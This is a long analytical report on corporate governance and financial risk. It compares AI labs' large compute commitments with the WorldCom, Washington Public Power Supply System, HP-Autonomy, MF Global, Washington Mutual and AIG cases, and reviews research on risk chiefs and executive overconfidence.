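
The outside directors did not know about the fraud, and Beresford and colleagues found nothing in the directors' papers that should clearly have revealed it. But some figures should have prompted questions, such as line costs, which stayed at 42 percent of revenue quarter after quarter while prices across the industry were collapsing.

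The board had ordered cuts in capital spending, and Sullivan's slides showed quarterly spending falling by about half between the end of 2000 and early 2002. It had actually fallen by about four-fifths, to $462 million, and the false entries made up the difference. Salespeople from Nortel, an equipment maker, noticed that WorldCom's orders didn't match the spending it reported, and a director who had talked to the staff building the network could have noticed too.

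In May 2002 Ron Beaumont, the chief operating officer, prepared a board slide that separated the real spending from the "Corporate" part, but Sullivan persuaded him to change it.

Directors could also have asked how much leased capacity was idle and what it would cost to end the leases. Sullivan might have lied to them, but the network managers had a list of the idle capacity. The outside directors had almost no contact with managers like these except during presentations, and the audit committee met for only three to five hours a year.

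### A power forecast that nobody checked

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public body that built power plants for local utilities, set out in the 1970s to build five nuclear plants. For the fourth and fifth, it signed take-or-pay contracts with 88 utilities, including cities, public utility districts and rural cooperatives, and sold bonds backed by those contracts. The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) describes its troubles.

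The case for the plants rested on a yearly forecast from a regional committee of utilities and their large industrial customers. Each large utility sent its own estimate, and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, prepared estimates for many of the small ones. The SEC (1988) found that the committee's planners checked the arithmetic and added up the numbers. The group's executive committee then approved the format, but nobody was responsible for judging whether the demand was plausible.

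The forecasting method had obvious faults. Many small utilities had only a manual from 1965 to work from. Some ignored how higher prices would affect electricity use. When a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility could include the factory's full demand in its forecast.

In 1974 the committee forecast average demand of 19,199 megawatts for 1981–82, but actual use was 15,105 megawatts. The difference of about 4,100 megawatts was more than twice the roughly 1,700 megawatts the two plants were expected to supply. The forecasters had cut their estimates every year, but never by enough. Investors saw each new forecast in the bond documents but not the record of earlier misses, which was the best evidence that the latest forecast was also too high.

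Small utilities were poorly placed to object. According to Financial History (2022), many balked at joining, and in June 1976 Bonneville's administrator warned that the agency might not be able to meet all their needs by mid-1983. A small utility that doubted the shortage had to question the supplier that had prepared the utility's forecast.

### How the money ran out

The two plants were supposed to cost $2.25 billion. By March 1981 the Supply System had sold bonds worth that amount, and the plants were 16 percent and 11 percent complete. Two months later it estimated their total cost at almost $12 billion.

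In November 1980 the Supply System's staff estimated that its five plants together would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted. The managing director rejected the estimate and adopted an increase of $1.38 billion. The Supply System never told investors about the staff's estimate. It had also set that year's budget at a level it had only a 20 percent chance of meeting, according to its own risk analysis.

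Lenders became harder to find, and from April 1980 each bond sale attracted only one bid. The interest rate on the bonds rose from 5.9 percent in February 1977 to 12.4 percent in December 1980, partly because rates were rising everywhere. After the new budget came out, the banks said they could sell more bonds only if the utilities started paying half the interest immediately. The utilities did not agree, and the Supply System abandoned the plants in January 1982.

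### Why the contracts failed to protect lenders

The contracts still required the utilities to pay for the abandoned plants. The bill would come to about $7.2 billion with interest, according to Brachtenbach (1983) in *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*. By April 1983, many of the utilities were refusing to pay while they challenged the contracts in court, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1983) reported.

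On June 15, 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled for the utilities. Washington's cities and utility districts have only the powers that state law gives them. The law let them buy electricity and own power plants, but under these contracts they would own nothing and might never receive any electricity. The court decided that the 28 Washington cities and districts had in effect guaranteed someone else's plants, which they had no authority to do. Those 28 were responsible for about 68 percent of the payments. Later rulings released the others, and the Supply System defaulted in July 1983.

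Some lawyers thought the ruling was wrong, including Degginger (1984), in *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*. But the risk already existed when the bonds were sold, because no Washington court had decided whether such contracts were valid. For earlier projects, the Supply System's lawyers had asked courts or legislators to settle such doubts. This time they gave an unqualified opinion that the Washington contracts were enforceable. The rating agencies relied heavily on the utilities' duty to pay, and kept the bonds at A1 and A+ until the Supply System stopped selling them. About a quarter of the bonds ended up in investment trusts that were sold mainly to individuals.

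The Supply System finished only one of the other three plants it was building in the same period. But Bonneville, with permission from Congress, had agreed to cover the bonds for those plants from its own revenue, and it was still paying in 1988. The lenders were safe even though two of the plants produced no power, because a solvent agency had a valid duty to pay them.

### How compute compares

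| | WorldCom's lines | The two nuclear plants | Labs' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | Market rates fell within a year or two | Built to last decades, but of little use unfinished | Chips age within several years; buildings and power connections last much longer |
| Resale | Difficult, because rivals were cutting prices | Nobody would take them over | Easy in 2026; probably hard if several labs have too much |
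| Firmness of contract | Heavy penalties for leaving | Seemed absolute, but void | Firm with the big cloud companies; 90 days' notice for SpaceXAI after early 2027 |
| Who bears the loss | Shareholders, then bondholders | Bondholders | Shareholders, then lenders and suppliers |
| Growth in demand | Far below the eightfold a year expected | About 1 percent a year, against a forecast of 5 percent | Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in one quarter of 2026; OpenAI's then stalled |

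Compute is riskier to buy than buried cable in one respect, since chips age faster. A cable owner can wait ten years for traffic, but an owner of idle chips can't, because newer chips will do the same work for less. WorldCom couldn't wait either because it was paying rent, and labs that lease their compute are in a similar position.

Fast growth helps a lab that has ordered somewhat too much. At the actual growth rate from 1978 to 1982, power demand in the Northwest would have taken about 28 years to catch up with the 1974 forecast. A lab whose demand doubles every year would make up the same percentage shortfall in about four months. The danger for a lab is that growth stops or turns out to be a small fraction of the forecast, as at WorldCom.

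A court is unlikely to void a lab's contracts as one voided the utilities', because that ruling depended on the limited powers of public bodies, and a Delaware corporation can generally bind itself to any lawful purchase. But even a valid contract is worth little to compute suppliers and their lenders if the lab can't pay. A lender to a data center with one tenant should study that tenant's revenue forecast at least as carefully as the lease.

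### Scarce so far

The best argument against both comparisons is that labs have been short of compute. Anthropic and Microsoft both ran short in 2026, whereas WorldCom had lines it could not fill and the Northwest's power shortage never reached the size that forecasters predicted. WorldCom's competitors were also slashing their prices, while Friar said that OpenAI's year-old equipment had gained value.

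This is strong evidence that the labs had not overbought by 2026, but much weaker evidence about the capacity they have ordered for 2029. WorldCom's engineers also feared a shortage when the company signed its leases. A lab can compare its forecasts with results as they come in, which the Supply System's investors could not easily do from the bond documents. By that measure, Anthropic looked better than OpenAI in late 2026, because it had beaten Google's revenue targets while OpenAI was behind its own plan.

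Excess capacity may also be harder to see at a lab than at WorldCom, because researchers can use the spare chips. A lab could have every chip in use and still have ordered far more than its customers will pay for. Its directors would learn more from comparing revenue with the compute bill, and both with the original forecast, than from asking how many chips are busy.

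## What happened when a finance or risk chief objected?

At Hewlett-Packard and the broker MF Global, directors heard a senior officer warn against a large bet and approved it anyway. At the savings bank Washington Mutual and the insurer AIG, executives shut out people whose job was to watch for risks. MF Global and Washington Mutual failed, AIG needed a government bailout, and Hewlett-Packard wrote off $8.8 billion.

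Judges or congressional committees looked into all four cases, so the evidence includes sworn testimony and emails from the time. This evidence is much better than the anonymous reporting on OpenAI. But these cases came to light because the bets went wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often objectors are right.

### Hewlett-Packard buys Autonomy

In the summer of 2011 Leo Apotheker, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard (HP), wanted to move the company from personal computers into software. He proposed buying Autonomy, a British software company, for $11.1 billion. That was about $5 billion more than its stock market value, according to *Autonomy Corporation and others v Lynch and others* (Hildyard, 2025), a London High Court judgment in HP's later fraud suit.

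Cathie Lesjak, HP's finance chief, thought the price for Autonomy was far too high. "I can't support it," she told the directors, according to a person in the room quoted in Fortune's *HP should have listened to its CFO* (2012). She did not suspect fraud. According to BloombergQuint's *Dead man walking as HP disputes burst open in Autonomy trial*, Léo Apotheker, HP's chief executive at the time of the deal, later testified that she had backed the reason for it but thought it was a poor use of HP's cash.

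Lesjak's case was hard to win because HP's forecast made the $11.1 billion price look cheap. HP had valued Autonomy at about $9.5 billion on its own and expected another $7.7 billion or so from combining the two businesses, for a total of about $17 billion. Directors would have had to distrust those figures to side with her.

Apotheker asked Ray Lane, the chairman, to exclude Lesjak from a board meeting the day before the deal, according to The Register's *Autonomy's financial reports?* (2019). Lane replied, "Probably unprecedented. I would think better to have them in the room." Lane also called a meeting of the outside directors without any managers. Apotheker testified that Lesjak had "blindsided" him, but she had written to Lane that she had tried to talk to Apotheker the week before and he "wasn't interested." Lesjak testified that after she spoke to the board, Apotheker told her she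 would lose her job, according to Treasury & Risk's *CFO Expected to Be Fired for Objecting to M&A Deal* (2019).

The directors therefore knew what their finance chief thought and had a chance to discuss it without the chief executive. They seem to have known less about Autonomy. The accounting firm KPMG had drafted a report on the company but never finished it, and Apotheker did not read the draft. On September 4, about two weeks after HP announced the deal, Lane emailed Apotheker that he was "still haunted by Autonomy." In the email, quoted in Fortune's *HP's Ray Lane tried to kill Autonomy deal* (2015), he called Autonomy a "roll-up," meaning a company that grows mainly by buying others, and said he did not remember the board discussing that when it considered the price.

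HP's board dismissed Apotheker that same month, before the purchase closed. Lesjak stayed until 2019. After the write-off in November 2012, Lane stepped down as chairman and two other directors left the board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shake-up on Hewlett-Packard board* (2013). HP also agreed, in a settlement with its shareholders, to set up a committee of senior managers to examine large transactions, Fortune (2015) reported.

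### How much of HP's loss came from fraud?

HP blamed about $5 billion of the $8.8 billion on accounting improprieties at Autonomy. HP sued Autonomy's founder, Mike Lynch, and its finance chief, Sushovan Hussain. In 2022 Hildyard ruled largely in HP's favor, finding that Autonomy had misrepresented its finances.

He took three more years to decide what the fraud had cost. He concluded that HP would still have bought Autonomy if its accounts had been accurate, but for £23 a share instead of £25.50. The High Court's *Press Summary of Conclusions in the Judgment of Mr Justice Hildyard* (2025) puts the loss at £646 million, or about $1.004 billion, on the 92.6 percent of the shares that HP bought from investors other than Lynch and Hussain. Losses on the shares it bought from those two, and smaller losses at Autonomy's subsidiaries, bring the total to roughly $1.1 billion before interest. That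 is less than a quarter of what HP had blamed on fraud, and about an eighth of the write-off.

The judge was scathing about the larger figure. HP's initial exaggeration of its claim was "without foundation," wrote Hildyard (2026), in *Approved Judgment*, and made the case much longer. He thought HP had arrived at the number mainly because its own share price had fallen and it needed to reduce the value of its assets, according to Computer Weekly's *Judge questions HP's exaggerated Autonomy loss claim*. He refused Lynch's estate permission to appeal, though it could still ask the Court of Appeal. (In the United States, a jury convicted Hussain of fraud in 2018, and another acquitted Lynch in 2024, a few months before he died.)

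The other $7.7 billion isn't all overpayment. Hildyard estimated what HP would have paid in 2011, while the write-off reflected what HP thought its assets were worth more than a year later. Part of the difference may come from how HP ran Autonomy, or from the fall in HP's own share price.

Still, the ruling supports Lesjak more than it supports HP. HP paid 49 percent above Autonomy's average share price over the previous 30 days. Hildyard estimated that if Autonomy's accounts had been honest, that average would have been between £13.50 and £15.50, so a bid of £23 would have been 48 to 70 percent above it. Even knowing the truth, HP would have paid a similar or larger premium. Hildyard acknowledged that this was a "broad brush" estimate of a negotiation that never took place. But if it is roughly right, the fraud raised the price by about a tenth and had little to do with HP's willingness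 to pay so far above the market, which is what Lesjak objected to.

### MF Global's European bonds

Jon Corzine, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, took over MF Global in March 2010. The company was losing money as a commodities broker, and he wanted to turn it into an investment bank. To pay for the change, MF Global began trading with its own money.

MF Global bought bonds issued by Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which were cheap because investors feared that those governments would default. It used the bonds as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured, and earned the difference between the interest on the bonds and the interest on the loans. Accounting rules let it record this profit immediately and take the bonds off its balance sheet. Corzine expected the governments to repay, because Europe had just created a rescue fund that would still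 exist when the bonds matured.

Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer, was responsible for measuring how much MF Global could lose and proposing limits. He worried that the governments might default, but also that MF Global could run out of cash before they repaid. Lenders could demand more cash as security if the bonds fell in price or if they began to doubt MF Global itself. A clearing house that stood behind the trades initially asked for as little as 3 percent, but by November 2010 it was asking for 15 percent on some Irish bonds. The same increase on MF Global's $6.3 billion position near the end would have required about $756 million. A lab that buys compute for 2029 runs a similar risk, because it may run out of cash before customers arrive.

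The main sources are the House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) for the limits and *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012) for the early objections.

| Date | Limit | Risk chief's position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | $1.0 billion | Roseman agreed, but warned of possible losses |
| September 2010 | $4.0 billion | Roseman's concerns were growing, and he insisted on consulting the board |
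| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Roseman presented management's request along with the dangers |
| March 2011 | $5.8 billion | Michael Stockman, his successor, supported it |
| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman supported it if the finance chief made sure there was enough cash |
| August 2011 | No further increase | Stockman had warned against one in July |

In November Roseman showed the directors what would happen if all the lenders demanded cash at once. Some directors thought this implausible, as Corzine and others had when they saw his scenarios earlier. The board approved the higher limit on condition that it would revisit the matter early in 2011.

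In September, the month Roseman took his concerns to the board, Corzine hired a search firm to find a new risk chief. In November he told Roseman to report to Bradley Abelow, the chief operating officer, who had been Corzine's chief of staff in New Jersey. He dismissed Roseman in January. Neither Roseman's testimony nor the committee's report quotes a stated reason, so only the timing suggests that his objections led to the dismissal.

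The committee's staff concluded that the new reporting line "deprived the board of an independent assessment" of the risks. That seems too strong for 2010, since Roseman presented his worst cases to the full board in November. He told Congress that a lack of transparency about the risks did not cause the failure. The new reporting line may have mattered more later, when his successor also had to report to Corzine's old colleague.

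Stockman denied being a "yes man," according to *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*. He supported the first increase he was asked about, but by July 2011 he was urging Corzine to offset some of the risk and prepare a contingency plan. On July 30 he wrote that he did not support a larger position. Stockman's change of position is better evidence for Roseman's view than Roseman's own testimony, because Stockman first supported the trade and reached a similar conclusion within about six months.

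The directors had doubts too. In June they asked to meet without management, and Corzine remarked outside the meeting that if they did not think he was the "right guy," maybe they should find someone else. They then approved $8.5 billion. He reportedly made a similar offer in front of them in August. By offering to leave, Corzine made it harder for the board to vote against the bonds and still keep its chief executive.

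In August the directors decided to let the position, then about four and a half times the company's equity, shrink as the bonds matured. In October MF Global reported another loss, investors learned how large the position was, and rating agencies cut the company's debt to junk. Customers and lenders pulled out, much as Roseman had assumed in his scenarios. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 31, 2011, with a $1.6 billion shortfall in its customers' money.

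The House Financial Services Committee's Republican majority blamed Corzine in its staff report. Democrats agreed with some of the findings and published an addendum on others, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Capuano Releases Addendum to Majority Staff Report on MF Global* (2012).

### Shut out at Washington Mutual

Ronald Cathcart became Washington Mutual's chief risk officer in December 2005. The bank had already decided to make fewer traditional fixed-rate mortgages and a larger number of risky loans, including subprime loans and loans that let borrowers pay so little that their debt grew. The risky loans earned more as long as house prices kept rising.

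Cathcart told the Senate in *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (2010) that he had sent executives and the board numerous reports on weak controls. Regulators also asked the board every year to fix problems at Long Beach, the bank's subprime lender. The directors therefore knew a good deal about the bank's careless lending. Cathcart tightened some standards, and new subprime lending fell significantly in 2006, but he had no control over how Long Beach approved its loans. He recalled in an oral history for Duke University (2022) that the risk officer in the home loans division reported both to him and to the head of the business.

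In late 2007 and early 2008, as the losses began, executives left him out of meetings about the crisis, stopped sending him board papers in advance and dropped him from the board's agendas. He feared that neither the directors nor the regulators were seeing current estimates of the losses, which were rising at an unprecedented rate. He took his concerns to the regulator and the board. In February 2008 he told one director that he could no longer do his job.

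Kerry Killinger, the chairman and chief executive, dismissed Cathcart within weeks. Cathcart doesn't say what the director did with the warning. Regulators seized the bank that September, in what PBS NewsHour's *Former WaMu Exec* (2010) calls the largest bank failure in US history. Killinger told the same Senate hearing that the seizure was unfair. According to KPBS (2010), Cathcart's predecessor, James Vanasek, testified that he had also met resistance when he tried to curb risky lending, so the trouble went beyond a clash between Cathcart and Killinger.

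### Kept from the numbers at AIG

Joseph St. Denis, an accountant who had worked in the enforcement division of the US securities regulator, joined AIG Financial Products in 2006 and at first reported to its finance chief. This unit of the insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts under which it would pay if certain debts, including packages of mortgages, went bad. Part of St. Denis's job was to give AIG's head office a clearer view of the unit's accounting.

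St. Denis (2008) wrote to a House committee that in June 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told him he was doing a great job and should keep working closely with head office. By August Cassano was shouting at him for finding accounting errors at a gas storage business in which the unit had invested. In early September St. Denis returned from vacation to find himself demoted on an organization chart. He also learned that a buyer of the swaps was demanding billions of dollars in collateral, which alarmed him because colleagues had always said the swaps could never lose money.

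St. Denis resigned, then withdrew his resignation after Cassano reassured him. Later that month, Cassano told him he had "deliberately excluded" St. Denis from valuing the swaps because "you would pollute the process." St. Denis resigned for good on October 1.

St. Denis said he was no expert in valuing such contracts, which could have been an innocent reason to leave him out. But he was responsible for documenting the unit's accounting, and Cassano objected to the effect he would have on the result. During St. Denis's last week, Cassano's staff showed AIG's controller and others a model in which the swaps were still worth more to AIG than they cost.

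St. Denis told all this to AIG's chief auditor in October 2007, almost a year before the company nearly collapsed. It is unclear from his letter how much reached the directors. The losses on the swaps eventually led to a bailout of $180 billion, according to Life Insurance International. Cassano avoided prosecution. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported that he told a federal inquiry he had not expected actual economic losses and had been truthful about the accounting losses.

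### Did the cases follow the same sequence?

MF Global is the only case here in which executives excluded and then replaced the person who objected, and the company went on to take more risk.

| | Objection | Exclusion | Departure | More risk afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP | Lesjak opposed the price before the board | Apotheker asked for it and Lane refused | Apotheker left first | HP completed the purchase |
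| MF Global | Roseman warned Corzine and the board | Corzine changed his reporting line, but he still addressed the board | Corzine dismissed him | Yes, but limits had also risen before |
| Washington Mutual | Cathcart reported weak controls and growing losses | From late 2007 | Killinger dismissed him | No evidence of it; the bad loans already existed |
| AIG | St. Denis found accounting errors elsewhere, and never opposed the sale of the swaps | From September 2007 | He resigned | No evidence of it; AIG had already sold the swaps |

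Even at MF Global, Corzine did not need to get rid of Roseman to win the board's approval. The limit rose from $1 billion to $8.5 billion, and exactly half of that increase came while Roseman was still in his job.

Exclusion did the most damage at Washington Mutual and AIG, where it hid losses on bets the companies had already made. An outsider could learn a good deal from it about whether to trust the latest figures, but little about whether the original decision had been wise. A board should worry most when executives exclude someone from a subject that is plainly part of that person's job and the directors have no other source for the same figures. By that standard, Sarah Friar's reported absence from financial meetings at OpenAI would matter most if the directors had also stopped receiving her forecasts, which has not been publicly reported.

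At HP and MF Global, by contrast, the directors heard the objector's warning but found the chief executive's forecast more convincing. They might have done better to ask what evidence would change their minds. In November 2010, MF Global's board could have agreed to stop buying bonds if lenders demanded more security, as lenders were already doing for some of the Irish bonds that month.

### Intel turns down OpenAI

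In 2017 and 2018, Intel discussed buying 15 percent of OpenAI for $1 billion in cash, Reuters reported in 2024, citing unnamed people. The companies also discussed Intel taking another 15 percent if it supplied hardware at cost. Intel declined, partly because Bob Swan did not expect generative AI to reach the market soon enough to repay the investment. Its data center division also did not want to sell at cost.

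Swan was Intel's finance chief in both years, but from June 2018 he was also its interim chief executive. It isn't clear from the report whether he expressed his doubts before or after that, so he may not have been speaking only as finance chief.

The refusal looks expensive. At OpenAI's valuation of about $86 billion in late 2023, a 15 percent stake would have been worth almost $13 billion, though later investors would have reduced Intel's share. But OpenAI was still a nonprofit during the talks, so the two sides would have had to create something for Intel to own. OpenAI might also have developed more slowly if it had relied on Intel's chips. Swan was right for several years about how long the products would take, since ChatGPT did not appear until the end of 2022, but he was apparently wrong that this was a good enough reason to stay out.

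Intel never had to write anything off, and no committee called Swan to testify. Outsiders learned of the decision only because people talked to a reporter six years later. Amy Hood's pause at Microsoft became public sooner, mainly because analysts noticed the canceled leases. Many other finance chiefs have probably stopped good projects without outsiders finding out.

### The bets that nobody investigates

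Suppose companies make 1,000 large bets and 80 fail. Investigators study all 80 failures and find that a finance or risk chief had objected in 40. That result fits two very different situations, and the objections show foresight in only one of them.

| | Objectors have good judgment | Objectors are guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Bets they opposed | 200 | 500 |
| Failures among those | 40 (20 percent) | 40 (8 percent) |
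| Bets they did not oppose | 800 | 500 |
| Failures among those | 40 (5 percent) | 40 (8 percent) |

In the first situation, a bet that somebody opposed is four times as likely to fail as one that nobody opposed. In the second, both are equally likely to fail. The investigators' files would look the same in either situation because they contain only failures. To tell the two apart, someone would also have to count the objections to bets that succeeded.

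The same goes for exclusion, since chief executives probably leave finance chiefs out of meetings at plenty of healthy companies, where nobody has a reason to write it down. Witnesses are also selective. Cathcart and St. Denis described events after the outcome was known, and each had an interest in appearing to have seen the trouble coming. Lesjak's emails and the record of MF Global's limits are stronger evidence because they date from before the losses.

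A company can collect the missing information about its own decisions by recording in its board papers who objected to each large contract and why. After a few years, directors can compare the results of the opposed contracts with those of the rest. The finance chief may look worse than expected, as Hood might have at Microsoft in 2026.

Objectors can also be wrong most of the time and still be worth listening to. In the first situation above, four out of five of the bets they opposed succeeded. A lab would still be better off financially rejecting all of them if each failure lost more than four times what each success earned. That may well be true of compute contracts that could bankrupt the lab, but probably not of ones that would leave it with a few empty buildings.

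## Does an independent finance or risk function change what companies do?

Investigations of failed companies leave out the objections to bets that paid off, so researchers compare many companies, including successful ones. They have found that US banks with powerful risk chiefs came through the 2008 financial crisis better than others. But when a law later made banks appoint risk chiefs, their risk did not measurably fall. Finance chiefs are also too sure of their own forecasts, so the second opinion they give a chief executive isn't neutral.

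### Banks with powerful risk chiefs

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed companies that held 78 percent of US banking assets at the end of 2007. They built a yearly index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk function. Four of its six parts concern the risk chief: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent member who had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average. The researchers weighted the parts statistically, based on how the six varied together, rather than by judging which mattered most.

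The main risk measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Banks that scored high on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11 percent less tail risk in those two years, and 5 to 13 percent less from 1995 to 2010. At the average bank, the longer-run effect would modestly reduce the average fall on the worst days, from 4.7 percent to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent.

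The result closest to a compute decision is weaker. High-scoring banks at first seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but the link faded once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks, which held far more of these securities than their size alone would suggest. Their study is therefore poor evidence that a strong risk chief stops a company from making one big bet.

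By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or someone in a similar job, up from 40 percent in 1994, so merely having one can't explain which banks did well.

### Did the risk chief cause the caution?

A cautious bank might both take less risk and give its risk chief more power. A higher index would then be associated with lower losses even if the risk chief had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk functions afterwards, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Banks' attitudes to risk seem to persist even after heavy losses.

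The researchers tried several ways around the problem, including comparing each year's risk with the previous year's index and comparing each bank with itself over time. The second comparison removes the effect of any attitude that stays constant, but a bank could still have turned cautious, then cut its risk and promoted its risk chief at the same time.

To deal with that, the study used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000 to predict a bank's own index in later years. Those other banks presumably did not promote their risk chiefs because of the bank's own attitude to risk. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk. However, banks of similar size may have had other things in common that affected their losses, such as the kind of business they did.

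A final method used each bank's own history and gave the same result. The standard check on that method returned a perfect score, which usually means the model is too complex for the check to detect a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli say only that changes in attitude can't entirely explain their findings. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much of the effect the risk chiefs caused.

### Who the risk chief reports to

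*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whether it mattered whom a bank's risk chief reported to. The shares of the 85 US banks it studied lost an average of 26 percent between July 2007 and the end of 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk chief reported to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest, while those whose risk chief reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

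The differences are huge, but the first group had only seven banks and the second only six, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the gap. Aebi and colleagues also could not convincingly rule out that better-run banks chose the better reporting line. Their result is a reason to prefer direct access to the board, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be.

Having a risk chief in the top management team did not help by itself, as banks with one had much the same returns as banks without. Banks with a board risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. It had to meet an estimated six or seven times a year to match the returns of banks with no committee, and the average committee met about four times. This may be because banks with more complicated risks were more likely to set one up.

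### When the law required a risk chief

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of cause and effect because it forced some banks to change their risk oversight. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, before and after the law. It also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

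They found no benefit. In a later version, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), they tried 120 combinations of methods and risk measures. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of them, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not clearly different in the rest. Chance alone would produce a few percent in each direction, so the 3 percent isn't evidence of a benefit. The 14 percent is more than chance would suggest, but the combinations reuse the same banks, so one odd pattern in the data could show up many times.

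Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to compare those just above it with those just below, so the finding on risk chiefs depends on the before-and-after method. In the earlier version, risk fell strongly across banks after the law. If the banks that already complied were also improving their risk functions, comparing other banks with them would understate the benefit.

Both sets of findings can be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power a risk chief had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had one. A bank that appoints a risk chief only to satisfy a regulator can choose someone nobody listens to. The law required the risk chief to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from company filings whether this happened. A formal reporting line may therefore have much less effect than Aebi and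 colleagues' figures suggest.

Appointing a risk chief may even encourage risk-taking. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that banks that appointed one went on to hold more new and complex derivatives. The paper suggests that the new risk chiefs wanted to maximize returns for a given amount of risk, and thought derivatives were a good way to do it. Pernell adds, in a University of Toronto account, that other managers may have become less careful because risk now seemed to be somebody else's job.

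At an AI lab, a finance chief who finds cheaper loans or moves risk to a supplier makes each contract safer, and the chief executive may respond by signing a bigger one. Researchers who want more chips may also stop asking whether the lab can afford them if they assume the finance team has checked.

### How to measure an overconfident chief executive

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) examines how chief executives of large US companies managed their own money. Many had stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If an option lets a chief executive buy at $20 and the shares trade at $40, the prudent choice is usually to take the profit and invest it elsewhere, because the executive's job, reputation and savings already depend on the company. A chief executive who keeps putting this off, sometimes until the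 option's last year, apparently expects the shares to keep rising. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their exposure to their own company, for example by holding on to such options.

Investment rose and fell more closely with available cash at companies run by overconfident chief executives, especially where the company would otherwise have had to sell shares. Malmendier and Tate argue that these executives overrate their projects but also think investors undervalue the company. They therefore spend too much when they have cash, and hold back when they would have to sell shares at a price they consider unfair.

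This only partly fits AI labs. A lab that has to raise money from outsiders would be expected to invest too little if its overconfident chief executive dislikes selling shares. But a compute commitment lets the lab promise money years before it has to raise it, so that reluctance may not restrain the chief executive until the payments are due.

The option measure is imperfect, since chief executives might keep their options because of good news that investors don't have yet, or because selling would look disloyal. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Those who held their options late had many traits that people associate with overconfidence, but they also scored lower on general ability. Investment also followed cash more closely at companies with less able chief executives,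 so some of what looks like overconfidence may be ordinary poor judgment.

### Finance chiefs are overconfident too

*Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, uses ten years of surveys in which senior executives, mainly finance chiefs, forecast the US stock market. The executives were asked for ranges that would contain the actual return 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of their more than 13,300 forecasts did. Companies whose executives gave the narrowest ranges also tended to invest and borrow more, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

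Those forecasts all cover the same ten years of one market, so the 36 percent could have been quite different in a calmer decade. Forecasting the market is also not a finance chief's job. But the researchers wrote in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that executives also gave ranges that were too narrow for their own companies' projects.

An 80 percent range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th. If its forecasters were as overconfident as these executives, and erred equally in both directions, growth would fall below that scenario about 32 percent of the time instead of 10, and would exceed the forecast's 90th percentile just as often. A finance chief whose ranges are too narrow therefore underestimates the risk of buying too little computing as well as the risk of buying too much.

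Finance chiefs learn from their forecasting misses, but slowly. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. After a miss, the finance chiefs widened their next forecast range by about 7.5 percentage points on average, Benefits Canada reports, but needed to widen it by another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even those with the longest records never became well calibrated.

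The same study found that finance chiefs' forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average. A board that raises its finance chief's forecast to correct for assumed pessimism would probably be making a mistake.

A board can easily test its own forecasters, and it should include the chief executive. It could ask each of them ten separate questions, such as next quarter's sales of one product or the delivery date of one data center, and have them give ranges they are 80 percent sure contain the answer. A finance chief with accurate ranges would have only about a 3 percent chance of getting five or fewer right, while one as overconfident as the executives in the surveys would have an almost 90 percent chance.

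### Why finance chiefs give way

The finance chief's opinion matters only if the chief executive has to take account of it. For *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (2015), Graham, Harvey and Puri surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs about who makes which decisions. Chief executives delegated most where they needed the most help, and were least willing to share decisions on mergers and acquisitions. They also delegated less if they had been in the job a long time, knew a project especially well, or received more of their pay as incentives.

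A very large compute contract is more like an acquisition than an ordinary purchase, because it is rare, can decide the company's future, and often begins with a conversation between two chief executives. Founders who know a lot about compute would be expected to make that decision themselves. But the survey records what executives said about themselves, so it can't show whether shared decisions turn out better.

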